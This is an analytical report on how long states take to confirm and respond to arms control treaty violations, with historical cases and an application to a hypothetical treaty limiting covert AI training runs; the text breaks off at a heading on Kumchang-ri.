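# Stages of delay between detecting a treaty violation and an international response

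## What stages lie between detecting a treaty violation and responding to it?

A state that catches another breaking an arms control treaty rarely acts at once. Its analysts check the evidence, its officials debate what the treaty means, its diplomats talk to allies and to the accused, and an international body may take up the case. The response lag, the time from the first evidence of a possible violation to the first measure meant to stop or offset it, lasted years in some of the best-known cases. Governments could often tolerate that delay when the violation was a radar or missile that itself took years to build. An agreement to limit the training of AI models would leave less time to respond, since a hidden training run can finish in months. No such agreement exists, so the evidence on delay has to come from older treaties.

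### Why detection alone does not deter

Fred Iklé posed the standard question on this subject in his article *After Detection—What?* (1961), published while governments were debating how to detect violations of a nuclear test ban. Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought the debate neglected what happens after detection. He had already argued in a RAND Corporation memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), that the risk of detection deters a state only if it expects the consequences to outweigh the gain. A potential violator therefore considers how to escape the penalty as well as how to hide the violation.

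Brad Roberts (2001) explains in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* why Iklé considered most of the available penalties weak. International condemnation soon fades. Sanctions worry cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and the injured state may not want to spoil its other dealings with the violator. Military measures can be "restorative" or "punitive". Restorative measures return the balance to where it stood before the treaty, so the cheater risks little, or as Iklé put it, "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than if it had never cheated. They deter better, but they require the injured state to spend more on defence and make the arms competition more dangerous.

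A delayed response increases the incentive to cheat. Let *p* be the chance of detection, *G* the gain from undetected cheating and *C* the penalty after detection. Cheating pays whenever (1 − *p*)*G* > *pC*. Under pure restoration, *C* is zero, so cheating pays at any *p* below 1. If the response is slow, the violator also gains some benefit *g* before it takes effect. The condition becomes (1 − *p*)*G* + *pg* > *pC*, and under pure restoration cheating pays even when detection is certain. The Soviet leadership seems to have reasoned roughly this way about its radar near Krasnoyarsk. According to Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, it built the radar on the assumption that any US response would be tolerable.

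Roberts asked whether Iklé's pessimism was still justified forty years later. By then the United States had joined more than thirty arms control measures, and treaties had acquired inspectorates, commissions and review conferences that Iklé did not foresee. The UN Security Council had become the court of last resort. Roberts nonetheless concluded that the problem had "changed hardly at all", and he found few cases of restored compliance except where the violator's regime had changed, as in Russia. Allies doubted American evidence. In treaties with many members, most parties had little to fear from any given violation. Middle Eastern states, for example, showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's.

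Iraq also shows that accusers can be mistaken. Roberts treated its noncompliance as established fact, and Iraq did obstruct inspectors. But *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (2007), an expert study from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), records that investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no weapons of mass destruction. Some delay in responding to violations is necessary to avoid acting on a mistake.

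Koch and colleagues reach conclusions as gloomy as Roberts's. They studied four cases between 1919 and 2009, and the parties resolved the violation peacefully in only one. Koch and colleagues concede that the sample cannot show how often treaties deter cheating, because they chose cases in which somebody had cheated, but it is better evidence about what happens after detection.

### Treaties and terms

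In arms control, monitoring means gathering data, much of it through national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals interception. Verification is the judgment, made at the political level, of whether a party is keeping its obligations. Edward Ifft draws this distinction in *Witness for the Prosecution* and adds that people often use "verification" for both.

Five treaties supply most of the cases:

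- The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited US and Soviet missile defences to two sites each, later one, and required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the country, facing outward.
- The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It ended in 2019.
- The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 commits states without nuclear weapons to stay without them and to accept inspections, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).
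- The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons and lets a party request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site it suspects.
- The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban every nuclear explosion. It has not entered into force.

### The five stages

The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* divides verification into treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. These categories work well for the technical steps, but "resolution" covers everything from a quiet diplomatic query to withdrawal from the treaty, so an account of delay needs to divide the later steps more finely. The five stages below all follow detection, which is when a monitoring state first has evidence of a possible violation.

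In the confirmation stage, intelligence analysts, sometimes with help from international inspectors, assess whether a prohibited activity is taking place. They compare sources, request more images or intercepts where the evidence is unclear, and state how confident they are in their conclusion. The stage ends when they give policymakers a judgment they will stand behind. Waiting for certainty may not help, since new data can also make the evidence less clear.

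In a separate stage, the government as a whole decides whether the activity breaks the treaty. Ministries and their lawyers debate the question, and in serious cases the head of government decides. The stage ends when the government adopts a compliance finding, a formal decision that another state has broken the treaty. The US State Department, for instance, sends Congress an annual report that sometimes charges a "violation". Ifft explains that an inspection team in the field may identify an "ambiguity" but leaves the word "violation" to its government.

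In principle, the accusing government consults its allies next. Foreign ministries and intelligence services share as much evidence as they can without exposing their sources, and try to agree on a common position. Consultation ends once the accusing government knows which allies will back the charge or join in penalties, and has decided whether to go ahead without the others.

The accuser must then confront the accused state. US and Soviet diplomats usually did this in consultative commissions, closed standing bodies set up under each treaty, though leaders and foreign ministers also raised serious cases directly. The accused state may explain its conduct, deny the charge, make a counter-accusation or admit the violation. This stage ends when the accused state agrees to change course or the accuser gives up on talking. Ifft wants governments to exhaust quiet procedures before they make public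 charges. Doing so can lengthen this stage, but it also lets a violator stop without admitting guilt.

In the last stage, the members of an international institution judge the case collectively and may impose penalties. This institution may be the IAEA's Board of Governors, the Executive Council under the Chemical Weapons Convention or, above them, the Security Council. The stage ends when the members reach a decision or fail to reach one. Podvig and Woolf (2019) point out in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that US–Soviet treaties had no equivalent. Each side judged the other's compliance for itself, and the last resort was to leave the treaty.

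### Why the durations do not simply add up

Real cases seldom follow that order. US officials raised their INF concerns with Moscow in 2013, a year before they publicly declared a violation. Sometimes most of the stages are skipped. In 2007 Russia tested a multiple-warhead version of an existing missile, which the 1991 START treaty on long-range weapons would normally have ruled out. Podvig and Woolf report that Washington apparently chose not to pursue the matter. The treaty's commission agreed that a red-painted box on the new missile's container would distinguish it, and the test never became a compliance dispute.

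A case can also return to technical analysis after consultations with the accused state. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, but seismic signals left it unclear whether some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. Consultations led to a protocol under which each side could measure explosions at the other's test site. According to GCSP, analysts could then use those measurements to reinterpret the seismic data.

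The lag is therefore the time taken by the critical path, project planners' term for the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before. In a hypothetical case, a treaty bans a type of missile, and state B starts building it in secret. In the eighth month, state A's satellites pick up a suspicious launcher.

- A's analysts need five months to confirm the violation.
- Its ministries start three months after detection, working from the analysts' early drafts, and take six months to reach a finding.
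- Talks with allies start when confirmation is complete and last three months.
- Once A has both its finding and its allies' views, it confronts B for four months, gets nowhere, and orders defences against the missile.

A does not go to an international body. The four stages contain 18 months of work, but the lag is 13 months because the five months of allied talks overlap with the six months in the ministries. Early analysis takes three months and confrontation takes four. The allied talks finish a month before the finding, so speeding them up would not shorten the lag. Saving one month in the ministries would bring the order forward by a month, but saving a second would not help because A would then be waiting for its allies.

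### When the clock starts and stops

How long state A took to respond depends on where the count starts and ends. A defender of its record could say four months, from confirmation to the first protest. A critic could say 21 months, from B's first secret work to the order for defences. A harsher critic could say the delay has not ended, because B never came back into compliance. The choice of start and end points matters as much in real cases. The United States first complained about the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1983, and the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it in 1989. In *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, Jennekens and Lovett (1989) found that specialists in nuclear safeguards disagreed on how to define timeliness and how much of it inspectors need.

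The delay for state A is 13 months, counted from detection to the first measure meant to stop or offset the violation. Counting from B's first secret work would mix the violator's skill at hiding with the responders' slowness, while counting from confirmation would leave out the time between detection and confirmation, which can be long. A protest is too early an endpoint because it does the violator little harm, and a return to compliance is unsuitable because it may never happen. The date of detection can still be hard to establish, since an agency may hold a photograph for months before anyone notices what it shows, and governments seldom publish the date on which they first suspected a violation.

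### The condition for timely warning

A short lag is only useful if the response lands before the violator has what it wanted. Four quantities decide that:

D + L + E < R

D is the time from the start of the violation to its detection, L the response lag, E the time the response needs to take effect, and R the time from the start of the violation until the violator has what it wanted. The response is in time if D + L + E is less than R. Suppose state B violates a treaty and needs 30 months to field a useful force. State A detects the violation after 8 months, takes 13 months to respond, and needs 7 months to install its defences. The defences are ready after 28 months, two months before B's force. If B's denials had prolonged the analysis by three months, the total would have been 31 months and the defences would have come too late. If B had needed only a year, A would have been too late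 even with no response lag, because detection and installation alone take 15 months.

American officials have long used a verbal version of this test. In the 1970s they called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the risk. The Reagan administration's standard of "effective" verification also covered lesser violations that might call for a political response. Neither standard guaranteed a response. The Congressional Research Service notes that many analysts of the period expected the United States to detect Soviet cheating and then do nothing because it lacked the military means or political will, which would leave L in the inequality with no upper limit.

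US–Soviet negotiators got their margin mostly from the treaties' design, which Podvig and Woolf describe as intended to withstand a significant violation and still leave time for an adequate response. Where a treaty had little effect on the forces each side planned to keep, some extra missiles would not have changed much, so both sides could tolerate a slow process.

Nuclear safeguards offer no such cushion. The IAEA estimates a "conversion time", how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb, and sets a goal for how quickly inspectors should detect the diversion. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, compared the two:

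| Diverted material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

In the top two rows, inspectors could meet their goal and still find the weapon parts finished, so D exceeds R before anyone has begun to respond. Cochran thought the estimate for metal was realistic because he estimated that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He argued that even if inspectors detected a violation within the conversion time, the state would have its weapon parts before the agency's staff could report to the Board and the Board could report to the Security Council.

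The conversion times assume a well-prepared violator that has built its secret facilities, tested its processes and assembled the rest of the bomb. A less prepared state would take longer. Governments can respond to a well-prepared violator in time only if they have decided on the response beforehand. Koch and colleagues recommend identifying the most likely violations in advance and deciding, as far as possible, what to do about each. They admit that a government may not want others to know it is planning for its treaty partner to cheat, though they think this knowledge would help deter cheating.

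## How much time does a covert AI training run leave?

Under a treaty that limits AI training, the time a violator needs to get what it wants (R in the timely-warning inequality) could be as short as two months or longer than ten years. The two-month figure applies to a state that already has the chips and wants one finished model above the limit. The figure of more than ten years is a forecast for a state that works in secret with a small share of the world's chips and wants a decisive lead over its rivals.

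### What a training run is

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to predict the next fragment, or token, of a text. At the start of a training run, the weights are random. The computer predicts a token, compares its prediction with the real text, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers call this stage pretraining. In a second stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and developers reinforce whatever worked. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants in this stage.

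The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations per weight per token, so training a model with a trillion weights on 100 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI computing, lists xAI's Grok-3 of February 2025 as the first model above 10^26, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Its largest estimate for any run is about 5 × 10^26, for Grok 4. Companies seldom publish these numbers, so some are rough, and Epoch AI labels its figure of 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as speculative.

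Training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A year of growth at that rate from Grok 4, released in July 2025, would put the largest runs of mid-2026 at about 2.5 × 10^27 operations. A treaty limit of 10^27 would therefore fall slightly below the 2026 frontier.

In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) cites outside estimates that the largest training runs last three to four months. Run length has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. On that trend, runs would last a year by around 2029, though Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives a 90% interval from 2026 to 2036. Epoch AI considers runs of more than a year unlikely under current conditions, because chips and methods improve so fast that a developer who starts later can overtake one who started earlier on worse equipment. A treaty that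 slowed this progress would weaken the reason to keep runs short, and a patient violator with few chips might then accept a two-year run.

### How long a run above the limit would take

The length of a run in days is

T = C / (N × s × u × 86,400)

where C is the number of operations the run needs, N the number of chips, s the speed of each chip in operations per second, u the utilisation (the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice) and 86,400 the number of seconds in a day. Take 500,000 H100-equivalents, each as fast as one Nvidia H100 chip at about 10^15 operations per second, and a utilisation of 40%. Together they deliver 500,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400, or about 1.7 × 10^25 operations a day. A run of 10^27 takes them about 58 days. With 100,000 chips it takes about 290.

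| Size of run | 100,000 chips | 500,000 chips | 1.5 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 29 days | 6 days | 2 days |
| 5 × 10^26 (about Grok 4) | 145 days | 29 days | 10 days |
| 10^27 | 290 days | 58 days | 19 days |
| 5 × 10^27 | 4 years | 290 days | 96 days |

These figures depend on how the violator trains. A speed of 10^15 operations per second is roughly what an H100 achieves with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines the H100-equivalent by the chip's speed with less precise 8-bit numbers, 1.979 × 10^15. A violator that trained entirely in 8 bits at the same utilisation would need about half the time, or 29 days in the central case. An inexperienced team that lost time to faults and managed only 20% utilisation would need 116 days.

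The formula also treats the chips as one machine. Chips in scattered hiding places would need fast links, and heavy traffic between supposedly unrelated buildings could attract attention. A large run is still possible with scattered chips. Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across multiple clusters, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5.

### What has to happen before the run

A state that starts with nothing must first acquire chips. The best evidence on how fast it could do so comes from chip smuggling into China in breach of US export controls. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. At the median rate, a covert project would need more than three and a half years to acquire 500,000 chips.

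Smuggling has since grown, or researchers have found more of it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000, so if the median is right, more than half have not been publicly documented. At 40% utilisation, 660,000 H100-equivalents would finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 44 days. But no single project holds all of them, and the smugglers were evading export controls rather than a treaty under which inspectors count chips at the factory.

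The chips then need a building and a power supply. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which uses satellite images and permits, records that the largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years. Half a million H100s draw about 350 megawatts at their rated 700 watts each, not counting cooling, so a violator would need a power station or a large grid connection. Construction can overlap with acquisition, but together they might give other states two years or more to notice something before training begins.

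That warning disappears if the state diverts chips it already has. It could hide them before the treaty takes effect, while nobody is counting. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that developers have kept using older generations of chips for frontier training for roughly four years, so the hidden stock would lose value only slowly. Or the state could expel the inspectors from a declared data centre and start a banned run there. It would give up secrecy, but R would be little more than the length of the run, and a large declared site might hold enough chips to finish in weeks.

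Experiments also take time. Epoch AI compared three AI companies, including the Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs made up a minority of each company's spending on research computation. If a covert project spent one third of its computation on the final run and did everything on the same 500,000 chips, the work would take about 174 days instead of 58. A follower can copy methods that others have tested, so it should need fewer experiments. MiniMax's spending fits that expectation but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to show whether it generally holds.

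### Training after pretraining

Reinforcement learning adds time after pretraining, but a state could shorten its covert run by taking a model whose pretraining was legal and doing only the reinforcement learning in secret. R would then exclude pretraining, the longest part of the work. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

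OpenAI's history suggests how much models can improve without better pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the company's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all of its progress in that period came from later training and the move to reasoning models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found a similar effect in open-weight models, which anyone can download. Among those with equally good pretraining, capability scores still rose 52% as fast as scores at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure that the result carries over to the leading companies' closed models. If it does, a treaty that counted only pretraining would miss about half of the progress it was meant to control.

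### How much could a secret project hold, and how fast would it progress?

The most detailed public estimates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group around Daniel Kokotajlo, which published the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to move nearly all AI chips into data centres that each side can inspect. A supplement on covert projects considers a well-run Chinese effort to divert chips that begins a year before the deal. It estimates that China could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval) without giving Washington unambiguous evidence of a violation, even if the United States carries out its side competently. The median estimate, before any allowance for later detection, is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, out of about 200 million worldwide by the start of 2029. The scenario describes a smaller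 project with about 500,000.

Other accounts of the plan use similar figures. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote a small part of the scenario, says that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% untraced, which is close to the pessimistic end of the supplement's range. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that states could declare.

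These percentages give very different values of R when applied to the chips that exist now. *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis, counts 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025. If 1.5% of them were hidden, that would be about 300,000 chips, enough to complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in 96 days. The same run would take four years with 0.1% hidden, or about 20,000 chips.

The smuggling figures give some reason to doubt the low end. The median estimate of 660,000 chips smuggled into China is about 3% of that world total, more than twice the top of the supplement's range. The two numbers measure different things, because many smuggled chips are probably in commercial data centres that China could declare or investigators could find. Still, the supplement's range depends on searches for chips working much better than export controls have.

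The AI Futures Project's estimate of speed is far more reassuring. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that a covert project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, and gain a decisive strategic advantage. The calculation starts from computing power, which the group regards as a main driver of research progress. About half of the 200 million chips in the scenario are used for open AI research, 200 times as many as a secret project with 500,000 chips would have.

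The same secret project can have an R of two months and an R of ten years. With 500,000 chips, it could exceed a training limit of 10^27 FLOP in 58 days. But legal projects might have much stronger models by 2029, in which case its own model would not give it a decisive lead. If the treaty instead held everyone to 10^27 FLOP, the same run would put the violator ahead of every state that complied.

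Critics have challenged the ten-year figure mainly over algorithms. After publication, one reader argued that researchers might discover and publish a learning method so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. Defenders replied that the plan includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress, and one participant attributed about 90% of this progress to large-scale computing. The reader wanted penalties for researchers who share new ideas. The AI Futures Project answered that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, though it was open to stricter rules if governments would support them. Another participant noted that secrecy would not protect the deal if both governments knew the method, since each could use it secretly.

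A second critic argued that if a human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could run the equivalent of more than a million brains, or fewer brains at faster than real time. The AI Futures Project replied that algorithms leak to covert projects while chips do not, which is why its plan lets legal computing power grow and holds back algorithms. This answers the objection only as long as nobody knows how to write such an efficient program. The group has said that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain. The ten-year figure comes from a model, and there is no past case to test it against.

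Letting legal computing grow also has a drawback. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has called the extra chips "dry tinder" because states could quickly turn them to dangerous research if the deal collapsed. Limiting chips instead would avoid this problem but make each hidden chip matter more. A covert stock of 100,000 chips would give a state little advantage against hundreds of millions of legal chips, but a large one if other states had dismantled theirs.

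### Why finished weights change the problem

When the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar, it gave up whatever benefit the radar provided, but a state that dismantles a data centre after a training run can keep the trained model. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The violator can copy them within hours and hide the copies in several places. If it later promises to delete them all, inspectors cannot confirm that it has.

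States can protect the weights of legal models better than those of models trained in secret. Plan A would make inspected data centres' outside connections so slow that copying the weights out would take decades, and guards would search people for drives. But the owner of a secret data centre has no reason to install such protections against itself.

A response also loses value before the run ends. Developers save the weights at intervals so that a fault does not destroy months of work. If inspectors stop a 10^27-operation run halfway, the violator keeps a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, about as many as Grok 4. It would be somewhat weaker than a model from a run planned to end at that point, because developers usually tune the last stretch of training to the planned end. The violator could also move the saved weights elsewhere and resume training. R for a usable model is therefore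 shorter than the run.

The main counterargument is that a model's weights are useless until the violator has chips to run the model and time to turn its output into weapons, intelligence or better AI. Running a model takes about two operations per weight per token, so a trillion-weight model needs about 2 × 10^12 operations per token. An H100 working at 10% of its peak speed, a plausible rate for this kind of work, would produce about 50 tokens a second, which is roughly one working copy of the model per chip. Reducing a violator's supply from 100,000 chips to 1,000 would therefore reduce the number of copies it could run from about 100,000 to about 1,000.

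A late response can therefore still reduce the benefit of a covert training run if it takes away the chips used to run copies of the model. It does much less against uses that need few copies. A thousand copies may be too few to speed up a country's research much but enough to search an enemy's software for weaknesses. The benefit also fades if legal models overtake the covert one, which happens sooner under a treaty that lets the training limit rise than under one that freezes it.

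### Falling compute needs shorten the time

The calculations so far hold the size of the run fixed, but better methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how long the computation needed takes to halve, ranging from six to eight months. At the slowest rate, a model that takes 10^27 operations today would take an eighth as many in two years. The run would then last about a week on 500,000 chips and 36 days on 100,000. A treaty that kept its limit at 10^27 would by then allow much more capable models than its negotiators had intended.

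The pace may have picked up in 2026. Pachocki published pretraining results for OpenAI's models, measured as log-perplexity (loss), in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code that OpenAI had kept out of training. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

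This does not mean that R is shrinking seven times as fast, because loss falls with more computation as well as with better methods, and only better methods help a violator with a fixed number of chips. gw suggests a mundane explanation that combines the two. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing power that was already available. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who thinks efficiency gains are a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. He also reports a suspicion that the bend in the curve partly results from how OpenAI measured it, though he doubts this.

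Broader measures of capability show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. Until someone separates the effects of methods and spending in OpenAI's data, a halving time of six to eight months is a safer basis for estimating R than the slope since February.

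A small covert project may also gain less from new methods than a large company does. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little in small runs but a lot in large ones. A run of 10^27 operations is large enough to benefit, so this effect protects other states mainly against projects with few chips. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025 in very small runs of up to 10^19 operations. Better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two factors multiply, the computation needed fell 44-fold in six years, halving about every 13 months. A violator could also get data easily, since Patel and Han used public collections that anyone can copy.

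Astral Codex Ten concedes that a deal between distrustful states becomes impossible once a dangerous AI can be trained on as much hardware as a university has, and expects this to take decades if governments slow progress somewhat. Without such a slowdown, it could happen much sooner. If the compute needed for a 10^27 FLOP training run halved ten times, it would fall to about 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 H100-equivalents could finish in a month. Ten halvings would take less than seven years at eight months each, or about eleven years at 13 months each.

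## How long does it take to confirm a suspected violation?

In the cases below, confirmation took between three weeks and almost eight years. In one case, 47 years later, governments have still not settled what happened. The fastest judgment, on Iraq's weapons in 2002, was also the most damaging mistake. Much of the delay is spent waiting for something physical to happen or for permission to visit a site, and extra analysts cannot speed that up.

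### From a suspicious sign to a judgment

Confirming a suspected violation starts with collecting evidence, such as a satellite photograph of a new excavation, a seismic recording of a tremor, or an informant's report of a purchase. Inspectors have more tools at sites that a state has declared. The National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021) describes seals, cameras, instruments that run unattended, and swipe samples, which pick up traces of nuclear material for laboratories to analyse. Collection can still miss something large, as when American satellites did not detect the Krasnoyarsk radar until its construction was well under way.

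Officials then point their sensors at the site again, but imaging satellites follow fixed orbits, and cloud may cover the ground when one passes. Another look also helps only if something new is visible. In 2003 American satellites had observed movement between the building that held North Korea's 8,000 spent fuel rods and the plant that could extract plutonium from them. The Carnegie Endowment (2003) explained that to confirm the extraction, intelligence services needed a reliable informant, an intercept or physical evidence such as krypton-85, a gas that spent fuel releases during processing. Detectors could find the gas only after North Korea had started processing the rods and the wind had carried the gas far enough.

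Meanwhile, analysts test innocent explanations by asking what else they should see if each were true, then checking whether they see it. This step easily goes wrong. In *North Korea's Nuclear Program*, Froscher (2019), a retired CIA analyst, recounts that many people in the late 1980s took signs of a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear site, as evidence that North Korea wanted bombs. But the reactor there burned a type of fuel that corrodes in storage ponds, so its operators would have had to reprocess it whatever they intended.

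Froscher borrows a distinction between puzzles, which the right information can solve, and mysteries, such as what a government intends. CIA analysts had worked out by April 1984 that the reactor at Yongbyon could make large amounts of weapons-grade plutonium, but its purpose remained a mystery. In March 1989 they still wrote that it might belong to a civilian power programme. US assessments began to treat a weapons programme as a fact only in December 1991, more than seven and a half years after the first warning. The declassified papers mention no new technical finding that would explain the change. A treaty that bans an object or an activity whatever its purpose avoids this kind of delay, because analysts don't have to establish intent.

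A second source is most useful when it responds to a different physical effect. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes how the organisation that monitors for nuclear tests combines seismic waves, low-frequency sound in the air, sound in the ocean and radioactive particles. A fault in a seismometer would not also cause an air filter to detect xenon. However, seismic waves cross the globe in minutes, while radioactive gas can take days or weeks to drift to a station.

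Finally, the agencies have to agree on how confident they are. In November 1993 an American estimate put the chance that North Korea had already made one or two bombs at "better than even". The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, and three officials who worked on the policy later dismissed the estimate as "precision without accuracy". Twenty years later the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm, had "moderate confidence" that North Korea could fit a nuclear warhead on a missile. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. intelligence divide on North Korea is exposed* (2013) describes the confusion when a congressman read this out at a hearing and the country's top intelligence official replied that other agencies did not necessarily agree. Without a shared confidence level, politicians can cite whichever agency supports their view.

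The time needed to collect data, make new observations and, often, obtain a second source depends on satellite orbits, weather, how gas drifts and when the violator acts. People set the pace of testing explanations and agreeing on a level of confidence, so a government in a hurry can do both in a few weeks.

### What each alarm adds

Suppose analysts are watching 1,000 suspicious sites, and experience suggests that 50 of them, or 5%, hide a real violation. That starting figure is called the prior. An indicator raises the alarm at 90% of real violations and, wrongly, at 10% of innocent sites. It will go off at 45 of the 50 violations and at 95 of the 950 innocent sites. Only 45 of those 140 alarms are real, so a site with one alarm has about a 32% chance of hiding a violation:

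0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

The prior odds of a violation are 1 to 19. Each alarm is nine times as likely at a site that is violating the treaty as at one that is complying, so each alarm multiplies the odds by nine. The odds are 9 to 19 after one alarm, 81 to 19 after two and 729 to 19 after three, or probabilities of about 32%, 81% and 97%.

The multiplication works only if the sources are independent, meaning that a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from another more likely. Suppose that half the time a second source repeats the first, perhaps because an allied service is passing on a report from the same defector. The second source then also raises an alarm 95% of the time when the first alarm is true and 55% of the time when it is false. Its alarm therefore multiplies the odds of a violation by 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7, which raises the probability from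 32% to 45%, rather than to the 81% an analyst would report by assuming independence.

| Alarms | 5% prior, independent sources | 5% prior, later sources repeat the first half the time | 50% prior, independent sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 32% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 45% | 99% |
| 3 | 97% | 59% | 99.9% |

Honest analysts can look at the same photograph and disagree because they start with different estimates of how likely a violation is, as the right-hand column shows. An analyst who starts at 50% will be 90% sure after one alarm, while a colleague who starts at 5% will still think there is probably no violation. Better photographs narrow this gap slowly, and arguing openly about the starting estimates helps more.

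A second indicator's failure to detect anything is also evidence. If the indicator is of the same quality as the first, the odds of a violation fall by a factor of nine and the probability drops from 32% back to 5%. But if it would catch only one violation in five and never gives false alarms, the probability drops only to 27%.

### How much proof a response needs

How long confirmation has to last depends on what the government means to do with the answer. Let *p* be the probability of a violation, C_false the cost of acting on a false accusation and C_miss the cost of failing to act on a real one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false, and holding back has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Acting is the better choice when

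*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

A government can take a reversible measure that does little harm on evidence that would be far too weak for an irreversible one. An air strike on an innocent factory might do nine times as much harm as a missed violation, so the probability of a violation would have to reach 9/10 to justify the strike. Under the 5% prior, that requires three independent alarms. An unnecessary request for an extra inspection might do only a ninth as much harm as a missed violation, which lowers the threshold to 1/10, and the first alarm is enough. If each alarm takes two months to arrive, the inspection can go ahead after two months and the strike only after six. A temporary halt in chip deliveries under an AI treaty would have a threshold close to the inspection's, provided that suppliers could make up the lost deliveries later.

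C_miss should include only the harm that the measure would prevent. If an inspection would avert only a third of the damage, the threshold rises from 10% to 25%, which the probability after one alarm still exceeds. A symbolic protest that averts nothing should not pass the test at any probability. The harm from false accusations also accumulates. Among the 1,000 sites, inspecting after one alarm sends inspectors to 95 innocent places, and host governments may lose patience well before the last of these visits. The formula compares acting now only with never acting, so when decisive evidence is due next week, waiting may be better even above the threshold.

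### Kumchang-ri

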